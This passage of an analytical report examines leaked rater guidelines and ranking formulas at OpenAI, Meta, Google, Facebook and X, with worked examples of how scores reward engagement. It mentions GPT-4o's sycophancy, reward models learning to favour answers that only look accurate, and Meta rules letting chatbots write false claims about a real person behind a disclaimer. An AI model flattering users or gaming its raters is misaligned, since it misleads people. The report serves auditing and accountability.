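3. She rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated. The scale runs from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

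Under one of the guides, an excellent response should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and have a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Raters also help to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, for which its GPT-4o model had become notorious, and its use of emojis and "AI-speak".

Another rule forbids ChatGPT to present itself as human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives "I found some information" as an acceptable phrase, and "as a chef, I like to..." and "I know what that's like" as unacceptable ones. The rule affects how reliable an answer seems as well as its style, because a chef's tip carries weight only if it comes from someone who has cooked the dish. Google's search raters give credit for first-hand experience, so a chatbot that imitated well-regarded web pages could easily learn to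 claim experience it doesn't have.

The rules on warmth and flattery are harder to apply together. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw, and ChatGPT praises the idea before mentioning the flaw. One rater might find this appropriately warm and give it a 6, while another finds it sycophantic and gives it a 3. An auditor couldn't explain the disagreement from the scores alone, but could see from the written critiques that both raters noticed the same sentence and read the rules differently.

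### Whether the raters check facts

Tom's Hardware, summarising Cox's report, also writes that Project Lily does not grade factual accuracy, apart from flagging obvious mistakes. That seems to conflict with the guide, which includes accuracy in its definition of an excellent response. Both could be true if raters mark down errors they happen to notice but don't have to look anything up. International Business Times Australia's list of the project's aims covers flattery, emojis and tone but not fact-checking, which is weak support for this reading. The claim is plausible, but it rests on a second-hand account.

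If this account is correct, a fluent but false answer can get full marks, and a reward model trained only on such scores would learn to favour answers that seem accurate to a layperson.

It would not follow that OpenAI ignores accuracy. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates it separately, and for some questions, such as arithmetic, a computer can check the answer. What matters then is how OpenAI combines the results. As an illustration, suppose it adds them up:

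total = h + w·a

An answer's total score might be h + wa, where h is its Project Lily score, a is 1 if a separate check finds the answer correct and 0 if not, and w is the weight OpenAI gives to correctness. A correct but stiff answer with h = 4 would then beat a false but charming one with h = 6 only if w is greater than 2. Nothing published about Project Lily gives a value for w or confirms that OpenAI adds the scores together.

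OpenAI's replies to Cox were about privacy. The company said that a filter removes personal details before contractors see a conversation, and conceded that the filter makes mistakes. After publication it pointed to a page on its site telling users that people may review content to "improve model performance". That phrase could mean training a model on the scores or only testing it with them. The leaked material does not identify the model either, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

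Someone with only ChatGPT's answers could count the emojis and test the medical advice. Frequent errors in the advice would be a serious fault, but she could not tell whether the raters had missed such errors, a second team had missed them too, or w was too small.

### How the scores can depart from the guide

The worker Cox interviewed complained that the guidelines keep changing and contradict one another. Tom's Hardware reports that this happens "often", and International Business Times Australia reports "at times". Under such guidelines, even a conscientious rater produces inconsistent data. If OpenAI tightened its rule on emojis mid-month, a score of 5 from the first week would mean something different from a 5 from the last, and a model trained on both would learn a blend of the old and new rules.

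Some raters have AI make the judgement for them. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published a week after the first report, draws on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. All three confirmed that they were banned from using AI for the work, and two knew of people who had lost their jobs for breaking the ban. One of the three said this happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

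OpenAI's projects also have reviewers who check other contractors' work, partly to catch those who use chatbots to write it. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which one document describes as unreliable, or any other AI tool, including Grammarly. They look for repetitive wording, suspicious punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell suspected contractors what gave them away. These checks probably catch careless cheats more often than careful ones, and may also flag some honest contractors who use a lot of dashes. The number of dismissals is therefore a poor measure of how much of the data came from a chatbot.

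Mercor, a company that supplies many of these contractors, told Cox that it prohibits the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them. In its statement, Mercor did not say what happens to the ratings that person has already submitted. An auditor should ask, because removing the rater does not correct the data.

Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The report does not link this person to Project Lily. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

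The contractor is probably right to doubt it. Copying from a chatbot could do more damage than sabotage, as an invented example shows. Two answers are equally accurate, but one is short and the other padded, and 55% of conscientious raters prefer the short one. Raters who choose at random pull that figure towards 50% but never below it. Saboteurs who always pick the answer they think is worse would have to outnumber the conscientious raters to reverse the result. Now suppose instead that a share x of the raters paste in the verdict of a chatbot that prefers padding 90% of the time. The padded answer's share of the votes is

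0.45(1 − x) + 0.9x = 0.45 + 0.45x

This passes one half when x, the share of raters who copy, is greater than 1/9. Such a small share is enough because the copiers all make the same mistake. The effect is weaker when conscientious raters have a clear preference. If 80% of them liked the short answer, about 43% of all raters would have to be copying.

Employers can also cause bad ratings. A freelancer who rated answers for a leading AI lab told Bianet (*Humans in the machine*, 2026) that the client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that ran over. Under those terms, a rater who stops to check a doubtful claim risks going unpaid for the task, even if the guide requires the check.

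### How an auditor could measure the gap

The obvious method is to have experts rescore a random sample of answers that contractors have already scored, without seeing the original scores. The experts need the version of the guide that was in force when the contractors rated the answers. Otherwise the auditor will mistake rule changes for rater errors.

Suppose the differences between old and new scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. With 400 answers, the margin of error on the average difference is 1.96 × 1.5/√400, or about 0.15 points. That is precise enough for an overall figure, but if raters score flattering answers a point too high and an equal number of blunt ones a point too low, the errors cancel out in the average. The auditor therefore has to look at the flattering answers separately, and if only 40 of the 400 are flattering, the margin for that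 group is almost half a point. She would do better to include extra flattering answers from the start.

Two experts should score each answer independently. If they disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the original rater, the guide is probably too vague and retraining the contractors won't help. The summaries from the second step of the task can help narrow down the fault. For example, a rater may have applied the guide correctly but thought the user wanted a recipe, when the user wanted to know whether the dish was safe for a diabetic.

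To test whether raters catch errors of fact, the auditor could add answers with known mistakes, some obvious and some that only a specialist would notice, and see how the scores change. Re-rating by experts will not reveal these errors if the experts share the raters' blind spots. The test would also check Tom's Hardware's claim directly. If the obvious mistakes lower the score and the subtle ones do not, the claim is right in practice, whatever the guide contains.

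Some of the necessary records probably exist. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported in January 2026 that Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. If the software logs each task, an auditor could compare how fast a rater works with how often she agrees with the experts. The main obstacle may be privacy, because each new expert is another stranger reading users' conversations. In some of the cases Cox saw, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret.

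### Meta's standards for acceptable answers

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News published the Reuters text as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document is more than 200 pages long and defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. Meta confirmed it was genuine.

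The rule most relevant to information quality allowed a chatbot to create false content if it openly said the content was untrue. For example, it could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, a claim labelled "verifiably false" in the document, as long as it added a disclaimer. The standards also barred chatbots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend".

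Both rules depend heavily on wording. Anyone can copy the article without the disclaimer. The rule on advice would not by itself prevent a chatbot from avoiding "I recommend" and giving the wrong dose of a medicine as general information.

The standards are strong evidence of what Meta would tolerate from its chatbots, but weak evidence of what it was optimising them to produce. They include a caveat that acceptable answers are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Because they only set a minimum, they don't help a rater choose the best of several answers that all meet it.

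An outsider who asked Meta's chatbot for the article about the royal and received it would not have known whether the answer was a malfunction or permitted. The document shows that it was permitted, because it records approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist.

The headlines were about other passages, which allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called those examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company removed them after Reuters asked about them. Contractors who trained the chatbots from this document would have learned that such conversations were allowed, even if a separate policy forbade them. Meta did not comment on the example of the royal, did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and declined to share the new version. A second spokesperson later announced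 new protections for teenagers and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

### Meta's chatbots and user retention

Business Insider reported in July 2025 on documents from Alignerr, a company that Meta had hired to help train customisable chatbots to message users first. According to the guidelines, Project Omni, as the work was called, would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. In a sample message reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wishes the user a harmonious day, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers film recommendations.

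This is more direct evidence of a commercial aim than the Google emails about query growth, because the aim appears in guidelines for the people doing the training rather than in arguments between executives. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, freelancers simulated and evaluated conversations in one of Meta's internal tools. If they preferred messages that a user would find hard to ignore, a preference for retention could have entered the training data without any engineer writing it into a formula.

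The quoted sentence does not prove that this happened. It names two aims without a rule for choosing between them, and companies often give business reasons when introducing a project without turning them into scoring criteria. An auditor would want to see the scoring form, because retention would be part of the target if raters had to judge how likely the user was to reply, but might be only a hoped-for result if they judged whether a message was relevant and welcome.

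Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages. A chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it would stop if the first follow-up went unanswered. These limits are some evidence that Meta was not aiming only at retention, since that aim would favour trying again. But a company concerned only with retention might also limit the messages to people who had already shown an interest, to avoid annoying everyone else.

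### Gemini's raters and subjects they don't know

The leak about Google's chatbot Gemini is the smallest of the four, but it includes both an old rule and its replacement. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 on instructions for raters at GlobalLogic, one of Google's contractors. Under the old rule, raters without "critical expertise" in a subject, such as coding or maths, were to skip the task. The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. They could still skip tasks that were missing much of the information or involved harmful content requiring a special consent form.

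One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the new wording should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy.

That depends on what Google does with the notes. If it counts a non-expert's score only towards style, the new rule gives it more data and loses little. If each answer gets one overall score and nobody reads the note, a neatly formatted but wrong answer gets a good score from someone who could judge only the formatting. The rater would have little chance to learn the subject while rating. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a 2025 Guardian report in which a GlobalLogic worker described pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

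Google also stated that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. It has told the public almost exactly the same thing about search ratings, but the court record showed that it also uses those to train ranking components. That is a reason to ask whether Google also uses the Gemini ratings for training, but no comparable record exists to show whether it does.

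### How much weight leaks can bear

The programmer Willison (2025) called documents like Meta's some of the best documentation available of how these systems can be expected to behave. A good reason to agree is that companies write them for people who have to apply them, so they contain specific examples that public statements of principles leave out. However, they are better evidence of what a company wanted from its workers than of what its chatbot does. Stone acknowledged that Meta enforced its rules inconsistently.

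The selection of material is a bigger problem. Reuters had more than 200 pages and published the most shocking examples, so it is impossible to tell how typical they were. Coverage of Project Lily concentrated on privacy, so the public knows more about what personal details the raters see than about what separates a rating of 4 from a 5. Contractors who talk to journalists may also be unhappier than those who don't. An admission of sabotage is believable because it reflects badly on the person making it, but it doesn't show how many others do the same.

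Dates also matter, because a guide that changes every few weeks may be obsolete by the time a journalist gets a copy. Reporting can also prompt changes, as when Meta edited its standards in response to Reuters's questions. The Gemini leak is small but unusually useful because it includes both versions of the rule, so readers can see what Google changed. An auditor could also compare ratings from before and after the change to find out whether non-experts had begun to give high scores to wrong answers.

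None of the four leaks includes the code or settings that turn a rater's score into a reward, so they cannot show what the training optimised for. An auditor can still use them to decide which records to request. For Project Lily, the auditor could start with every dated version of the guide, the scores with the raters' critiques attached, and the training configuration that shows whether those scores are used in a reward and how much weight they have.

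## Facebook's point system for meaningful social interactions

A 2021 leak from Facebook included the point values that the company used to turn people's behaviour into a target. Frances Haugen, a former member of its Civic Integrity team, copied more than 1,300 internal documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. These Facebook Papers describe a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which Facebook (now Meta) began using in early 2018 to decide which posts people see. They also contain several years of staff research and argument about the metric's effects.

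### How the points add up

MSI gives a post points for what people do with it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, lists the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as love, haha or angry), or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

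*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz that first described the system, lists some event replies at 30 points, but its values for likes, reactions, comments and reshares match those in the other account.

A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "You are a complete idiot" would therefore earn 30 points, but "So happy for you" would not, because it has only four words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

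Suppose a nurse posts accurate advice about the flu vaccine and a neighbour posts a false claim that the vaccine causes flu. The numbers below are invented. Everyone involved is a friend of the post's author, and the multiplier for friends is assumed to be 1.

| | Nurse's post | Neighbour's post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 300 (300 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Reactions | 10 love (50 points) | 30 angry (150 points) |
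| Plain reshares | 2 (10 points) | 10 (50 points) |
| Significant comments | 5 (150 points) | 25 (750 points) |
| Total | 510 points | 970 points |

The neighbour's post wins easily, despite having only 85 interactions to the nurse's 317. Its 25 comments would add 750 points even if they all came from friends explaining that the claim is false. The angry faces matter much less, since the neighbour's post would still win by 820 to 510 if they were worth nothing.

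The multipliers can reverse the result. If only strangers had argued under the neighbour's post, it would have scored 291 and lost. The formula therefore substantially reduced the points a post earned from quarrels between strangers, but not from quarrels between friends.

These points measure what people have already done, but to rank a feed, Facebook has to predict what each user will do. If the ranking used the same weights, a 2% chance of a significant comment would be worth 0.6 points, as much as a 60% chance of a like. A post that almost everyone would mildly enjoy could then rank below one that a few people would feel compelled to answer.

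### How Facebook chose the weights

Facebook decided in November 2017 to make MSI its goal for the News Feed, and had a first version ready by the end of the year. Metz quotes an internal note from December 21 in which someone asked how the team could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in little over a month.

Facebook relied partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries, which asked what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. For a simple random sample of that size, the random error is at most about 0.4 percentage points. But Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. Without such questions, the survey could show that people value comments from friends, but not whether they value arguments with them.

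People told Facebook that who they interacted with mattered more than how, which supports the use of multipliers. Many also placed little value on having their own posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. That is hard to reconcile with giving 30 points to a reshare with a few words attached. Facebook could reply that such a reshare starts a new conversation, which the sharer may value even if the original author does not.

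The weights also drew on experiments in which Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. "Meaningful" therefore partly meant "likely to make the author post again", which is rather different from what the metric's name suggests and can't be inferred from the table of weights.

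Facebook told CNN that it had also tested MSI at three strengths on a subset of users before launch. It said the change was not a "sea change" because its ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares.

### The public reason and the internal one

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (December 2017), a post on the company's website about social media and well-being, said that Facebook should be a place for meaningful interactions with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the new ranking the following month. He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

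According to the internal documents, another reason was that staff feared users might eventually leave Facebook altogether. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz quote a training video in which an employee mentions both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the business risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

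The two reasons are compatible, and Zuckerberg told the public that the change should be good for the business in the long run. But he presented it as a sacrifice when one of its aims was to stop a decline in activity. Haugen later complained to the US financial regulator that Facebook had misled investors about the change, according to BNN Bloomberg.

Facebook's later decisions are better evidence of its priorities than either explanation. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video. An internal note from 2019 proposed making up the loss of daily users by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. Yet Zuckerberg had said that passive video was worse for people. Bringing it back because daily use had fallen suggests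 that well-being was not the main objective.

In early 2019 the ranking team also concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the app. So the team had been using MSI at least partly to increase visits.

Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the 2019 note that Metz describes records an increase in time spent looking at News Feeds during 2018. The two figures may cover different periods or different parts of the app. According to both accounts, the change helped the number of daily users overall.

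### What Facebook's researchers found

Some of the effects were good. According to one memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares, and a team of data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. Someone who sees a post after a long chain of reshares may not know who first vouched for it or where its claims came from.

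A November 2018 research memo on whether Facebook rewards outrage found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. It found a similar pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could produce both. The memo nevertheless concluded that publishers' financial incentives did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

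In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in negative campaigning. Politicians have a motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks, but these complaints also made the parties themselves look bad.

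The complaints also show why a metric can get worse after launch. Before the change, Facebook could measure how often people argued under existing posts. Once parties and publishers knew what got attention, they wrote different posts. A short test on a small share of users would largely miss this, because a party has little reason to rewrite its campaign for a few percent of its audience.

### The angry reaction

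Nieman Lab (2021) quotes an employee who asked before launch whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. A colleague replied that this was possible.

Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. After several changes, Facebook decided in September 2020 to cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

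The steps in between are unclear. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* says Facebook cut the angry reaction alone to 4 points in 2018, while Metz reports that all reactions still had equal weight in December 2019 and that the angry one had dropped to 1.5 before it went to zero. Techdirt also objects, fairly, to headlines that contrast "five points for anger" with one for a like. Love, haha, wow and sad also earned five points each, so Facebook did not single out anger for promotion, although some of the five reactions turned out to be associated with bad information.

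There was an argument for keeping some weight on anger. As Techdirt notes, staff pointed out that anger can help people organise against corrupt or autocratic governments. An angry face under a report of police violence may well be aimed at the police rather than the report. According to the proposal for the final change, the choice between 0 and 0.5 followed a discussion with the communications department about which number would be more "externally defendable". This suggests that public relations influenced the choice between those two numbers, though it doesn't explain why Facebook wanted to cut the weight at all.

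After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. A simple before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence, because the change came about a month before a US presidential election. If the result is right, Facebook had accepted the harm for almost three years without gaining any activity.

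### Downstream MSI

Researchers were most worried by the part of the ranking called "downstream MSI". When Facebook decided whether to show someone a post, it predicted how that person would respond, and also how likely people further down the chain of reshares were to comment on it or share it.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how this changes the order of a feed. Let a post's score for one user be

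S = D + p·C

where D is the expected points from her own response, p is the chance that she reshares the post, and C is the expected points from everyone who sees it afterwards. A friend's photo has D = 1.5 and nothing downstream, so S = 1.5. A post about a miracle cure has D = 0.6, p = 3% and C = 40, so S = 0.6 + 0.03 × 40 = 1.8. The cure goes first, although the user herself is more interested in the photo. She sees it partly because she might pass it on to people who will argue about it.

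Removing the second term puts the photo first again. Early tests at Facebook showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and the company made that change in the spring of 2020. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists the launch announcement among the documents that the news site Gizmodo published.

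The change depended on a classifier, a program that decides whether a post is about civic matters or health. A false rumour that the classifier doesn't recognise keeps its downstream points. Facebook's undated plan *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* gives this as the reason to try removing the downstream share component from all content in countries at risk of violence, where the civic classifier often had poor coverage. The experiment was to run for a month, with 1% in a control group and 3% divided among this measure and two others. Those two slowed fast-moving reshares and reduced the reach of posts at least two reshares deep.

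The plan describes all three measures as having "proven effects" on misinformation. In the comments, a colleague asked whether the evidence about deep reshares came only from the US. A reply cited some analysis for India and Indonesia and apparent success in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The team intended to measure misinformation and inflammatory content alongside "core growth metrics", including MSI itself.

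In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change beyond civic and health posts. In a memo after their meeting, she wrote that he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This sentence is the most revealing in the published record because it gives a rule for what to do when the metric and the quality of information conflict. The rule is also biased, because MSI counts the comments and reshares that false posts attract. A measure that stops those posts from spreading will tend to lower MSI, so under the rule, part of the measure's success would count against it.

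The memo is Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg said, and it doesn't define "material". Zuckerberg did not rule out the change and might have accepted a small loss. In August 2021, over a year later, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

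### What the memos add to the weights

Anyone who had the table of weights and the definition of a significant comment in January 2018 could have worked out that arguments would score more points than quiet approval. The employee who asked about controversial posts relied only on the planned weights. An outside auditor who read the same document might have asked the same question, and the reading alone would have justified a test.

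An auditor could not have learned from the weights how large the effect was, because that depends on how often users comment on false posts compared with true ones. She also could not have learned how the points interacted with the rest of the system. Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post it considered bad, but Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed. The safeguard would have looked sensible on paper, so an auditor would have had to run it on real scores to discover that it failed.

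The memos add evidence that Facebook knew about the formula's effects. By November 2018 its researchers had described the incentive for outrage, by April 2019 one of them had proposed limiting deep reshares, and by April 2020 the chief executive had heard a proposal to extend a fix that had worked on civic and health posts. Someone who had seen only the formula could reasonably have taken its effects for an oversight, which is a fair description of the launch but not of Facebook's later decisions.

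### What BuzzFeed's chief executive could see

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, reached a similar conclusion to the researchers' from outside the company. In the fall of 2018 he emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post on things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. The post had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed had trouble getting attention for its posts on self-care and animals. He wrote that MSI ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He also complained about junk science and gross images, and said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

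Peretti had more than outputs to work from, because Facebook had announced that it would favour interactions. He also had unusually good data for an outsider, from BuzzFeed's own traffic and what he could see of other publishers' posts.

He still could not tell whether the post did well because of the ranking or because of its audience. People may share a post about race because they enjoy arguing, and it might have done just as well under the old formula. Finding out would have required showing the same post to similar people under both formulas, which Facebook could do but BuzzFeed could not. He could count 16,000 comments but didn't know that each significant one was worth 30 likes. If all of them qualified, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes from equally close connections.

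He also could not establish what Facebook already knew or whether a fix existed. He had an interest in the answer because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. Facebook's data scientists took the email seriously and flagged it in a memo, though an executive could easily have dismissed it as a complaint from a publisher that was losing readers.

### Facebook's defence and the limits of the leak

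Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the researchers' main finding was that the ranking rewarded divisive and false posts, which it could do even if people were already divided.

Backstrom argued that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook has an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. But the integrity team did find the damage and propose a remedy, and Zuckerberg would not adopt it widely if it lowered MSI too much. Monika Bickert, the head of global policy management, went further than Backstrom and told the Associated Press, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021). Facebook did reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts, where false claims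 probably do the most harm. But if Stepanov's memo is accurate, Bickert's denial is too sweeping.

In Platformer's interview *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity employee warns that many of the people writing in the papers had no part in the decisions they discussed. Most of the papers are posts and comment threads from Workplace, Facebook's internal social network, where anyone could write about anything, and some people posted to put off their real work. Most names and job titles are redacted in the released copies, so readers often can't tell an informed analysis from a passing remark.

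The documents in this case vary a good deal by that standard. The people doing the work wrote the note with the final weights and the plan for the experiment, and Stepanov was describing a meeting at which she had presented. The question about controversial posts is weaker evidence, even though it proved right, because staff at a large company make many predictions and journalists have little reason to report the wrong ones. Another employee's comment that Facebook had polarised their mother is moving, but it describes only one family.

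The collection is also selective. Haugen chose what to copy, and she had worked on a team that dealt with harm. Gizmodo then withheld two parts of an internal series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. The papers are strong evidence about particular decisions, but this selection makes them a poor basis for estimating how often Facebook put information quality first.

### Engagement targets in the 2026 trials

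Trials in 2026 made more of Meta's internal goals public, though these cases concern addiction and harm to young people more than the quality of information. One exhibit in an Oakland case brought by US states was a 2016 email stating that Instagram's overall company goal was "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Jurors in Los Angeles saw a Meta document which said that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the evidence against Google, YouTube's owner, only as documents showing that top officials knew of harm, and quotes no comparable target.

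A company-wide goal shows what managers would count as success, but it is weaker evidence about ranking than a table of weights because it doesn't specify which signals engineers used to pursue it.

In March the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The Oakland trial ended on August 26 without a ruling on the states' claims, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The judge has approved the deal. It includes an option for teenagers in the participating states to use a non-personalised feed, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*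 (2026). At the end of October Meta also settled with the remaining plaintiff in a second Los Angeles case. YouTube had already settled, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant expected to go to trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

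## X's published ranking code, with and without its weights

X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking formula itself. On March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, it put much of its recommendation code on GitHub, a website where developers share software. In January 2026 it published the code of a new system without the weights, the numbers that set how much each user action counts. It added them in August.

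For X, this report uses "weights" only for the numbers that engineers choose by hand, such as 0.5 for a like. It uses "trained parameters" for the numbers set inside a model during training.

### How the feed scores a post

For each post that might appear in a user's "For You" feed, a model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. With the main weights from 2023, the rule was

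score = 0.5·P(like) + 13.5·P(reply) + 75·P(reply that the author responds to) − 369·P(report) + other terms

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 code, lists the positive weights, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the penalty for reports. The formula uses predictions about what one user will do and doesn't count the likes and replies a post already has. A reply has a weight of 13.5 and a like has a weight of 0.5, so a 1% chance of a reply adds as much to the score as a 27% chance of a like. A reply that the post's author responds to has 150 times the weight of a like.

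Suppose a pharmacist explains why a drug was recalled, and someone else falsely claims that the drug causes infertility. The probabilities below are invented, and the points each one adds are in brackets.

| Predicted action | Pharmacist's post | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% (0.100) | 4% (0.020) |
| Reply | 0.5% (0.068) | 3% (0.405) |
| Reply that the author responds to | 0.1% (0.075) | 0.3% (0.225) |
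| Report | 0.001% (−0.004) | 0.02% (−0.074) |
| Total | 0.239 | 0.576 |

The false claim scores much higher than the pharmacist's post, although the user is five times as likely to like the pharmacist's. Despite its size, the penalty for reports would reverse the order only if the chance of a report rose above about 0.11%, more than five times the figure in the table.

### What readers learned from the 2023 code

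The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes the main discovery, a standard engagement prediction system of the kind most large platforms use. Facebook's points for meaningful interactions worked on the same principle. In both systems, a hostile reply adds as much to a post's score as a grateful one.

Readers could easily get even the weights wrong. *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* reproduces an early reading in which likes got a 30-fold boost, retweets a 20-fold boost and replies none, almost the reverse of the real order. The code contained two rankers, a light one used by the search index and a heavy one that scored the feed, and the numbers in the early reading probably came from the light one.

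*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, used the heavy ranker's documentation but valued a reply at 27 retweets, whereas the weights above give 13.5. The figures probably differ because Twitter changed the weights. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, reports that the company soon replaced the original set on GitHub.

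The main code does not show the weights X uses, because it defines them as adjustable settings with 0.0 as a placeholder. *Engagement Weight Calculator* notes that X can set them anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 without deploying new code. An auditor with an exact copy of the code could therefore still be wrong about what it rewards.

Readers of the code also found labels such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat", which show that Twitter's software singled out Musk's posts and sorted some authors by party. Engineers can use such labels to boost posts or just to count how often each group appears, so the labels are a reason to look for a boost but don't prove there was one.

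The larger gap was in the predictions. Engineers hadn't written down what makes a post likely to get a reply, because the models had learned it from records of what users did. Twitter released neither the models nor the records, and the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that it couldn't have released them. Protecting users' privacy is a good reason to withhold the records, but without them or the models, nobody outside Twitter could work out a real post's score.

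The published code also aged, so a reader in the summer of 2025 was mostly studying a system from 2023. Twitter did replace the weights, and *Reference & Glossary* notes a new release in September 2025, so Social Media Today is slightly too harsh when it writes that X never updated the code, despite Musk's promises.

### January and May 2026: a learned ranker without its numbers

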